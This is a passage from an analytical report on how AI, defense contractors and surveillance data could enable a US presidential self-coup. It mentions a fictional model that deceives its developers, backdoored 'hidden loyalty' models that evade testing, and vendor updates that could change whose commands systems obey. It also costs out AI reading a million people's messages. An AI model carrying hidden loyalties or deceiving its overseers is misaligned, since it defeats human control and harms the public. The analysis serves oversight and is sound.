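A president planning a self-coup would not need to win such a dispute, because another laboratory might supply what the first refused. Hegseth made this point when he mentioned the other vendors. Competition is a safeguard against any one laboratory, but it also makes it easier for a president to find a willing supplier. That supplier's employees might still object. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

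The appeals court's ruling may also discourage laboratories from building in the refusals that would make a self-coup harder. In principle, a model trained to reject unlawful orders should still do everything a lawful contract requires. But the word "deems" in Katsas's opinion gives the department much room to decide what the contract requires, and a company that wants government business may prefer not to test the limits.

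### The June 2026 export order

The government found it much easier to restrict who could use a model. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users and restored them only after the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Export rules can explain why an order about foreigners affected Americans. Under American law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic probably could not quickly check every customer's citizenship, and, like most AI laboratories, it employs many foreigners. The government was probably worried about cyberattacks, since a model that finds software flaws could help a hostile state break into American systems. In May, Michael had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate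 national security moment" because it was good at finding and patching such flaws.

Anthropic fought the Pentagon for months but complied with the export order, probably because a company may turn down a contract, while wilfully breaking export controls is a crime. If these two cases are a guide, the government can stop an AI company from serving other people far more easily than it can make the company work for it.

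In a self-coup, such an order could take the best models away from journalists, opposition parties and state governments, but it would not give the White House a working copy. For exclusive access, the president would also need a laboratory that kept serving the government while it shut everyone else out. The June controls ended within weeks, so nobody knows how long customers, investors and courts would tolerate a ban.

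### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press (2026).

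According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter is to review AI's risks and how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The Force does not seem to have published anything of its own yet.

The Force has no power over any model, so it does not give the president exclusive access to one. Its membership matters more than its charter, because its four leaders oversee intelligence, military technology, the federal workforce and the regulator that is investigating the laboratories, and all of them owe their current posts to the president. A president who wanted to trade lenient regulation for a laboratory's cooperation, or to coordinate the automation of the civil service, could do so through this group without creating a new body. Nothing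 made public suggests that the group has done either.

The Justice Department created a partner task force in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks them to, that they are opening an AI-related investigation, and again before they bring charges. The stated aim is to sort out overlapping cases. Political appointees could also use these notices to learn early about a case against a friendly laboratory, though prosecutors may skip the notices in an emergency.

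### A faction with its own AI project

A faction is a network of officials, officers or executives inside a larger institution who seek power together. It would lack the president's authority, so soldiers would have no duty to obey, for example, an intelligence chief who acted alone. A faction would therefore have to issue orders in the president's name or control something the president depends on, such as a secret government AI project.

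*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how such a group might form. After a leak reveals that the leading laboratory's newest model may be deceiving its developers, the government and the company set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. In one of the story's two endings, the committee slows development and makes the AI safe. This leaves a small group of people in control of a superintelligence, which they could use to take over but choose not to.

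The fictional committee's members can block one another, a check that is missing when one person commands the system. That protection is limited, because a president can dismiss the officials on the committee, and a majority of a small group can plot together. Unlike the fictional committee, the actual Super Intelligence Force controls no AI system, and its named leaders include nobody from a laboratory.

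Katzke and Futerman make the general argument against concentrating AI in a single project. People who want the United States to race China to superintelligence assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over every other state. If so, whoever controlled the superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the winning country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. A race would increase the danger because it would require speed and secrecy and leave no time for public oversight.

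They assume the military advantage for the sake of argument, so their conclusion is only as strong as that assumption. The step from foreign to domestic power is also less certain than they suggest. A system that could disable another country's missiles might not be able to police Chicago. But plotters inside the government might not need to police anything at first, if they could use the system to paralyse military communications while the rest of the army waited to see who was winning.

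Congress would find a single AI project easier to inspect than five companies if the project were open, but a government in an AI race would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out. A congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024. In December 2026 the strongest models still belong to private companies, so a faction would first have to gain control of one of those companies.

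### Courts, officers and Congress

Judges ruled against the executive in the Anthropic dispute, but almost six months passed between the designation and Judge Lin's final decision, and a self-coup might be over in days. Courts also defer to the executive in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

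Judges can be more useful before an attempted seizure of power, by limiting secrecy. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on future military technology that Musk helps to lead (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, 2026).

The threat of prosecution has weakened as well. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that presidents have at least presumptive immunity for their official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in power, while Chief Justice John Roberts dismissed such warnings as fearmongering. Subordinates do not share the immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes.

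Officers are the strongest obstacle at present, because every order to use force must go through them. However, the president chooses the top commanders and can remove them, as Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 2025. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but that is weak evidence of how serving officers would respond to an unlawful order. Autonomous weapons would gradually reduce the number of officers whose refusal matters. State governments, which have their own police and National Guard units, would also be an obstacle.

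Congress has the most time to act, and the midterm elections of 3 November made it more likely to do so. An early count gave Democrats at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. From January they can open investigations and compel testimony. But Trump has already directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to coordinate their responses with the White House, according to a news item listed in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

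The new majority cannot remove a president or override his veto on its own. Both require two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes, and Democrats would have only 56 if they won both seats that were undecided in the early count. An override also requires 290 votes in the House if every member votes, and Democrats could reach at most 277. A hostile Congress may also give a president a stronger motive for a self-coup, because it might open investigations that a friendly one would not.

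Congress's most useful power may be over money. The Constitution forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wanted to build an automated force would have to ask for the money repeatedly. Congress could agree to fund only systems that outside tests show will refuse unlawful orders. The president could veto the bill, but would then lose the funds.

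## US defense technology firms as the link between private AI and armed force

Much of the money Congress appropriates for automated forces goes to a small group of technology firms that build AI into weapons, command software and communications. The head of an AI lab would need their products to turn a model into armed force, and a president who wanted machines that follow orders would have to buy from them. As of December 2026, these firms own most of the code and write most of the updates, while military commanders still give the orders. It is less clear who could switch a system off in a crisis. Private power over military operations is best documented in satellite communications, where Elon Musk reportedly cut off service over part of Ukraine in 2022.

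### What the firms supply

| Firm | Main military product | Largest disclosed contract | AI models inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Lattice, software that links sensors, drones and weapons | Army, up to $20 billion over ten years (March 2026) | Mostly its own; a 2024 partnership with OpenAI covers counter-drone systems |
| Palantir | Maven Smart System, which finds targets and suggests weapons | Army, up to $10 billion over ten years (summer 2025) | Image-recognition models; Anthropic's Claude as of March 2026 |
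| SpaceX | Starlink and Starshield satellites, rocket launches | Launches, about $5.9 billion (April 2025); largest 2026 award $4.16 billion (May) | The satellites need none; SpaceX also owns xAI's Grok |
| Shield AI | Hivemind, software that pilots aircraft | Coast Guard, up to $198 million (2024), though later awards may be larger | Its own |

The largest contract figures are maximums. The U.S. Army (2026) said its deal with Anduril could be worth up to $20 billion, but that it has not committed that amount. The deal merged more than 120 separate purchases into one framework, and the first order was for $87 million.

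Anduril's Lattice software combines readings from radars, cameras and drones into one picture and passes instructions to weapons. The company's interceptor drones and cruise missiles also run on it, according to DroneXL (2026). In October the Army gave Anduril a separate contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the Army's new command network to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports that Anduril had won the lead role in June, after Lockheed Martin had spent almost a year on parallel development.

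Domestic agencies can also buy through the $20 billion deal. Anduril's president, Matt Steckman, called it "an ordering guide" open to any federal buyer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026). The Pentagon's counter-drone task force wants soldiers and federal agents to share data and coordinate their responses through Anduril's Lattice software. Shooting down stray drones is a sensible reason to connect them, but the same connection could help a president who wanted to direct soldiers and federal police together.

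Palantir, which also merges records for civilian agencies, supplies the main targeting software, Maven. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it stable long-term funding. Maven was already the armed forces' primary AI operating system and used Anthropic's Claude, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The appeals court's September ruling left Anthropic's exclusion in force, so Palantir presumably has to replace Claude. It is unclear how far it has done so.

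SpaceX has the widest reach. It flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The company says its contracts for Starshield, its satellite service for governments, are worth more than $6 billion (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts*, 2026). It also owns xAI, whose Grok models Hegseth said in January would run on Pentagon networks, so one company owns both a frontier AI laboratory and a communications network that armed forces use. No public evidence shows Grok directing weapons, but in a seizure of power SpaceX would need the cooperation of fewer outside firms than any other frontier AI developer.

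Shield AI's Hivemind can fly an aircraft without a pilot, satellite navigation or a radio link. A drone that needs no radio link is hard for anyone, including its manufacturer, to stop remotely, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the developer built in before take-off. In November, Shield AI agreed to buy Echodyne, a maker of counter-drone radars, for up to $5.3 billion, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

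### Code, updates, switches and orders

Anduril owns the Lattice code. In its contract announcement, the Army calls the software "proprietary, open-architecture", meaning roughly that other companies can connect their products to it but cannot freely read or change the core. Ownership matters mainly because it affects who can look for hidden functions. An army that cannot read the code has to test it from outside, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment showed how easily a narrow loyalty can go undetected when questioning is the only test. The Pentagon has required open designs in major programmes since 2019, but an official of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, says implementation lags, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs $20 Billion Army Award For Enterprise-Wide Counter-Drone Solutions*.

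A vendor can influence a deployed system more actively through software updates. Parks Hughes, who runs Anduril's air defence business, promised "a continuously improving Lattice capability", and each update can change how the system behaves. The Pentagon can review new software before installing it, but a review for security flaws may miss a change in whose commands the software accepts. The government raised a similar worry about Anthropic, though Anthropic refused a military use and neither Anduril nor Palantir has done so.

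A Senate committee has tried to reduce this dependence by adding a "right to repair" reform to its annual defence bill. The reform would make it easier for the armed forces to maintain what they buy. The full Senate had not voted on the bill by November, and one analyst expects the final law to be delayed until early 2027.

Whether a vendor can switch a system off depends largely on where it runs. Software on a closed military network can keep working after the supplier objects, at least until it needs support. Anthropic told the court in its case that it had no means of disabling Claude during military operations. SpaceX, by contrast, runs the Starlink satellites itself and can cut coverage over a chosen area.

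The Space Force is dividing control of its next satellite network. SpaceX is building the satellites and has design authority over the $2.29 billion backbone (SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority*, 2026). Viasat, another satellite company, will design and set up the operations centre that routes the data, according to UA.News' *US Space Force awards Viasat up to $450m Golden Dome contract*. Musk wrote in 2023 that the government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it. That would remove his legal right to shut it down, but his engineers might still be able to, because people who build and maintain satellites usually know how to disable them.

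Military commanders keep the authority to give orders, but private software shapes the information they act on. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and an Army corps reportedly used it to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people (Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). These figures come from different settings, but as an illustration, if 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At that speed, the company that designs how the software ranks targets would have a lot of influence over which ones people approve.

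### Starlink over Ukraine

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops trying to retake the Kherson region relied on Starlink to communicate. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage there. Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this", and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

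The account comes from three unnamed people who knew of the order, with support from Ukrainians who described the blackout. One witness said the blackout lasted several hours and another said several days. The three people who knew of the order believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a concern some senior American officials shared. A few months before the report, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it.

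Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage in Crimea to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Even in Musk's version, a private citizen decided whether a country at war could use his network for an attack. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink offensively.

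If Reuters is right, the order in the Kherson case passed through very few people. Some employees were shocked, but the staff who received it carried it out. They were satellite engineers, and following the order probably felt less like a military act to them than firing a weapon would to a soldier. A plotter who needed only to disrupt communications might face similarly little resistance.

The US government is better protected against SpaceX than Ukraine was, because it has its own satellites, radio and cables, and its police can act against the company. The Communications Act also lets a president take over communications facilities in wartime. This limits a private owner's power, but it would help a president planning a self-coup.

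Drones are increasing the Pentagon's dependence on SpaceX. During a global Starlink outage in August 2025, two dozen unmanned Navy boats drifted off California for almost an hour, according to Jeans, in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Earlier that year, a Navy safety report found that Starlink struggled to control several vehicles at once, according to MarineLink.

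The government also depends on these firms. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. Musk soon withdrew his threat, but NASA's lawyers had already begun to ask whether it counted as notice of termination. The government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue (Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*, 2026). Losing that revenue would hurt SpaceX, but the company could probably survive, while the government would struggle to replace its launches quickly.

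### Musk's "robot army" and Amodei's drones

On an earnings call on 22 October 2025, Musk asked Tesla's investors to approve a pay package that could be worth $1 trillion. Tesla was developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Musk wanted a larger stake in the company and asked whether he would have influence over the "robot army" it might build. He said he meant "not control, but a strong influence", according to Futurism. He also said he should have enough votes to influence the company but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*, 2025). Shareholders approved the package in November.

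The remark is poor evidence of any plan to seize power, because Musk was arguing about shareholder votes and Tesla sells Optimus as a civilian machine. His own test of good governance is more revealing when applied to SpaceX, which runs Starlink. He controls 85% of the votes there, according to Semafor, and SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, states that he can control the election of the board. The other shareholders therefore could not dismiss him.

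In March 2026 Amodei warned that a single leader could in theory control an army of 10 million autonomous drones, with no soldiers who might refuse orders (Business Today). He was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over this kind of weapon, so the warning also supported his company's position. The number is hypothetical, and no country has such a force. The argument depends on whether all the drones would accept orders through one system, not on their exact number, because a leader with dozens of incompatible fleets would still need many people to run them.

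### Competing vendors or a single point of control?

A more reassuring reading is that competition prevents any one company from seizing power. Lockheed Martin competed with Anduril for the Army's command network. Three companies share the Space Force's latest launch awards, according to Defense Daily's *$985 Million For Launches Awarded By Space Force*. The Army has promised that its deal with Anduril will not replace competition on future programmes, and Anduril itself said in its October announcement, "No single company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control stack". Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers rests on the same idea.

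One worry is that these firms compete less than their number suggests. Mathews (2026) writes that the Pentagon is making big bets on a select few start-ups. Palantir and Anduril work together on TITAN, an Army targeting programme that received $192 million in September (Giangreco's *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*, 2026). Having two suppliers protects the Army from either one only if each can do the other's job. If a unit needs one company's communications and another's targeting software, either company could disable it.

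Market share would help decide between these readings, but contract values are a poor measure of it because a company could earn little from a program that carries every order. Better measures would be the share of armed units that receive orders through one firm's software and the share of drones that fail without one satellite network. The available figures suggest a worrying concentration in communications and targeting. SpaceX operated about two-thirds of all active satellites in mid-2025, and every regional combatant command uses Maven (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Command software is less concentrated so far. The drones that soldiers used in the Army's large desert test in July were not yet connected to the new network. But III Armored Corps has begun replacing its older network with the new one, which removes a possible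 fallback.

Interoperability should be judged by whether a unit can replace one supplier and keep working. In the Air Force's programme for drones that fly beside fighter jets, Shield AI's software has flown Anduril's aircraft, because the service owns the standard that connects them. This suggests that suppliers can be replaced, at least for aircraft. Exercises in which an Army division had to work without Lattice, or the Navy's boats without Starlink, would show whether the same is true elsewhere. It also matters whether the government holds the keys that authorise updates, and whether different firms' products contain the same underlying AI model, because a hidden loyalty in that model would affect all of them.

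The drawback of making suppliers easy to replace, already seen in the Anthropic dispute, is that a president can turn to a more willing one. When Google left Project Maven in 2018 after protests by its employees, Palantir took over (CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Judging by how such systems work, common standards that let the Pentagon swap suppliers would also let one commander direct machines from all of them. Interoperability would therefore make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a president. Government-owned standards would protect against both only if they also required every manufacturer's machines to reject unlawful orders.

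## Surveillance data available to a US president

A president who wanted to send police or soldiers after opponents would first have to find out who they were and where they lived. The federal government already holds much of this information. Agencies need a court's approval to collect some kinds of data but can buy others without it. Staff time also used to limit surveillance, because somebody had to read what the government collected, but AI is removing that limit.

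### Section 702 and Americans' messages

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme once a year. It reviews the kinds of intelligence the government may seek and the rules for choosing targets and handling their messages, but analysts choose the individual targets.

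When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI and three intelligence agencies can then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant, for example by name or email address. The government argues that it needs no warrant because it collected the messages lawfully, but some judges have doubted this. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a federal judge in Brooklyn who ruled that the FBI's searches for one US resident's messages violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. She did not exclude the evidence, however.

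The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the latest counts. Its term "U.S. persons" includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets (estimate) | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI searches for US persons | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for US persons at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 |
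| Targets under individual court orders (estimate) | 602 | 606 |

The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. Under a 2024 law, FBI staff must justify each search in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit it within 180 days. Before the law passed, the surveillance court had counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches in a 2022 opinion, including searches for George Floyd protesters, January 6 suspects and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to *Locke Step*.

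The recent counts may be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to a WIRED report reposted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance. The government missed its 13 September deadline for releasing the ruling and had still not published it in early December. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has claimed that over 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules (Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*), but that figure is unreliable if some searches were never logged.

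### The lapse in June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), but Congress moved the date to 12 June. In late April the House voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029. A Senate motion to take up the House bill failed 47–52 on 5 June (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension. Democrats objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director, and 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

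Collection continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before the lapse remain in force until they expire, and that companies must still comply with them. The Brennan Center calculates that the court's last approval runs until 17 March 2027. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

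The attorney general, the CIA's director and Clayton have asked Congress to renew the law by 9 December. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). One supporter, the Democrat Jim Himes, will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) quotes him as saying he has seen "zero evidence of abuse", but also reports that in 2025 the FBI closed an office that monitored for abuses.

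If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. It would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The surveillance court issued 278 such orders in 2025, so it could not plausibly issue orders for 350,000 targets.

### Executive Order 12333

In June two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Presidents already authorise much foreign surveillance this way. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence collection that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not cover, mostly outside the United States. The attorney general approves the rules that the agencies follow, and no court reviews the programme each year. The agencies can pick up Americans'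 messages in the process, and ODNI's annual report does not include a count of searches of this material.

A president can amend an executive order alone, so the foreign intelligence powers that rest on one are the easiest to widen. However, an order cannot lawfully override a statute, and it does not let the agencies compel American companies to help. After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush nevertheless approved surveillance without the required court orders, and some phone companies helped. The legal limit therefore depends on officials and companies being willing to insist on it.

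### Location data and the Supreme Court

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain days or months of a phone's location records from a wireless company. On 29 June 2026, in Chatrie v. United States, the Court extended this to about two hours of location data police had obtained from Google after a robbery. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3. The police had a warrant, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether it was valid.

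In both cases the police compelled a company to produce the data. Data brokers collect similar personal information and resell it to customers, including federal agencies. Courts have not directly decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy this data, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*. In practice, agencies can buy it without a judge's approval.

The argument for allowing agencies to buy data is that buying it on the open market forces nobody to do anything, and that people agree to share their location when they install an app. Chatrie weakens the second point, because the majority held that accepting an app's terms does not give up constitutional protection. It did not address the first, since Justice Elena Kagan's opinion concerned what happens when police "demand the information".

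Federal agencies buy some personal data instead of obtaining it by warrant or court order. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2023 that immigration and border agencies had bought phone location data without following privacy rules. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought access to a PenLink tool that tracks phones through commercial location data. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys such data, which is officially called commercially available information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counts Section 702 searches, but no official report includes a count of these purchases, so the public does not know how many Americans they cover.

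### Merged records and immigration enforcement

The government also holds tax returns, benefit claims, health insurance records and visa files, which people have to hand over. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing them between agencies, but it exempts law enforcement requests and "routine uses" that each agency defines for itself. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, and the next month the IRS agreed to share some immigrants' addresses with ICE. Federal judges blocked some transfers of this kind in 2025 and allowed others.

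Merged records become much more useful in a surveillance platform, which combines them with camera and communications data so that officials can search for and track individuals. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build one, ImmigrationOS, which helps officers choose whom to deport and follow each case. In November 2026, a group of 27 House Democrats wrote to 12 technology suppliers of the Department of Homeland Security, including Palantir, PenLink, LexisNexis and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, to ask about their contracts since January 2025 and how they handle data (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Their party will be able to compel answers from January 2027.

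Immigration agents need to know where people live, whom they live with and where they drive, and most immigrants share homes and cars with citizens. A platform built to find deportable immigrants will therefore hold data on many Americans. The way such platforms work suggests that using one against a president's opponents would mainly require new search criteria. Public evidence does not show that ICE's platform has been used to compile a list of political opponents.

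### Flock cameras and a study of six systems

Police also collect data of their own. Flock Safety's cameras photograph number plates in more than 6,000 American cities and let police search for where a car has been. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Flock with British police vans that use facial recognition, an Amsterdam welfare fraud detector, the Israeli army's Lavender targeting system, the Moscow metro's face-payment system Sfera and a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang. It traces each system from its conception to its current state to identify features that help a government repress people.

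Flock's customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police departments, own the data their cameras collect. Federal agencies can still obtain the data through informal sharing, which lets them get around state laws that limit access. Officers must log a reason for each search, but investigators have found many entries too vague to audit. Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. Sania and colleagues conclude that a fragmented system can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible for it.

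Moscow's Sfera is the clearest example of a system introduced for one purpose being used for another. The city introduced it so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and had arrested some former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun.

Sania and colleagues argue that a country's type of government does not fully explain which dangerous features its systems have. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that democracy offers little protection, because they chose only six systems, relied mostly on sources they examined in mid-2025, and left the features that restrain abuse for later research. Only Amsterdam was confirmed to have dismantled its system, after audits found bias. Outsiders also know little about the American case. Bernard (2026) notes in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems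 Can Enable Authoritarianism* that the researchers found more technical detail on the Xinjiang platform than on Flock.

### The security case

These powers also help the government stop threats. Officials credit Section 702 with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing it would "increase risk to the Joint Force" (quoted in Senate Republican Leader, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, 2026). Some searches for Americans are meant to find victims of foreign plots or hackers. Location data helped police identify the suspect in Chatrie, and plate readers help them find stolen cars.

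The figures on intelligence value strongly support collecting foreigners' messages, which few people in Congress oppose. They are much weaker evidence against requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages. The added workload for the surveillance court is a more persuasive objection to warrants. If every FBI search in 2025 had needed a court order, the court would have received 7,413 requests, about 27 times the number of individual orders it issued. Congress could reduce the load with exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent, such as hacking victims.

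A warrant application also leaves a record that outsiders can check. Investigators found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Critics of warrants cite the case as evidence that judges can be misled, but Locke Step argues that investigators could count the errors only because the FBI had made its claims in sworn applications.

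### What it costs to read a million people's messages

Suppose an agency has about 1,500 words of text a day from each of one million people, enough to cover a day's messages for many people. That is about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per person, or two billion in total. At $2 per million tokens, an AI model could read it all for $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need six minutes for each daily file. A million files would take 100,000 hours, so the agency would need 12,500 people reading eight hours a day, and more to cover weekends and leave. At $30 an hour, wages would come to $3 million a day, 750 times the cost of the model. An organisation that size would also be hard to hide and contain many people who might object.

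The $4,000 excludes the cost of obtaining, storing and cleaning the data, and of generating the model's responses. It assumes that the model reads everything once, although finding a conspiracy might require rereading months of messages together. It also excludes the work of checking people flagged by mistake. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, officials would have 1,000 false leads to check, and if each took an hour, this would occupy 125 people full-time. AI thus shifts the staff shortage from reading messages to following up on leads, but a government that wants to intimidate people can skip the checking.

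AI that can read intercepted messages in bulk also undermines rules written for human analysts. The limits on Section 702 searches work best when an employee types in an American's name and the system records it. A model could read the whole collection and list everyone who fits a description, without anyone entering a name. The surveillance court's objection to unlogged filters suggests that it would treat this as a search, but it could do so only if it learned of the practice. The groups that wrote to Congress in November against a hurried renewal warned that AI makes compiling Americans' data "cheaper and easier than ever" (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*).

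### From a list of opponents to an arrest

Suppose a White House aide lists 5,000 donors and protest organisers and wants a reason to arrest some of them. The table shows a hypothetical path from that list to detention.

| Step | Who could stop it | Why they might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the list | An official who refuses or tells Congress | Much of the material is public, so few people need to know |
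| Search Section 702 data | The FBI supervisor or lawyer who must approve; later, auditors and the surveillance court | The president can replace senior officials; filters may leave no record |
| Add bought locations, tax records and plate sightings | A broker that refuses to sell; a city that stops sharing; an inspector general; a judge | People rarely learn that an agency has their data, so they cannot sue |
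| Have AI look for possible offences | The AI company, through its terms of use | Another supplier may accept the work |
| Bring charges | Prosecutors, a grand jury or the trial judge | An investigation can ruin someone before a court ends it |
| Detain non-citizens | A federal judge who hears a challenge | The arrest usually comes first |

Most of these steps don't require a judge's approval in advance. Inspectors general could examine the early steps, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's compliance had improved but called continued oversight "critical", according to California Insider's *Spy Power Set to Lapse Amid Standoff Over Trump's Intel Pick*. Companies have some leverage at the analysis stage, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that refusing can hurt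 them.

AI matters most when officials are looking for an offence to charge someone with. Many people have made a mistake on a tax return or a loan application, and AI could search thousands of files for such mistakes. The resulting charge may be accurate, which makes it hard to prove that the defendant was chosen for political reasons. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has required defendants who allege selective prosecution to offer evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before they can demand the government's files. Defendants have to find this evidence even though the government holds the data that would show it.

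Grand juries, which decide whether there is enough evidence for a serious federal charge, are less predictable. In December 2025, two grand juries declined to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general, whom Trump had publicly urged prosecutors to charge. Judges and trial juries could also reject a weak case, though losing might not matter to a president who only wanted to keep an opponent busy before an election.

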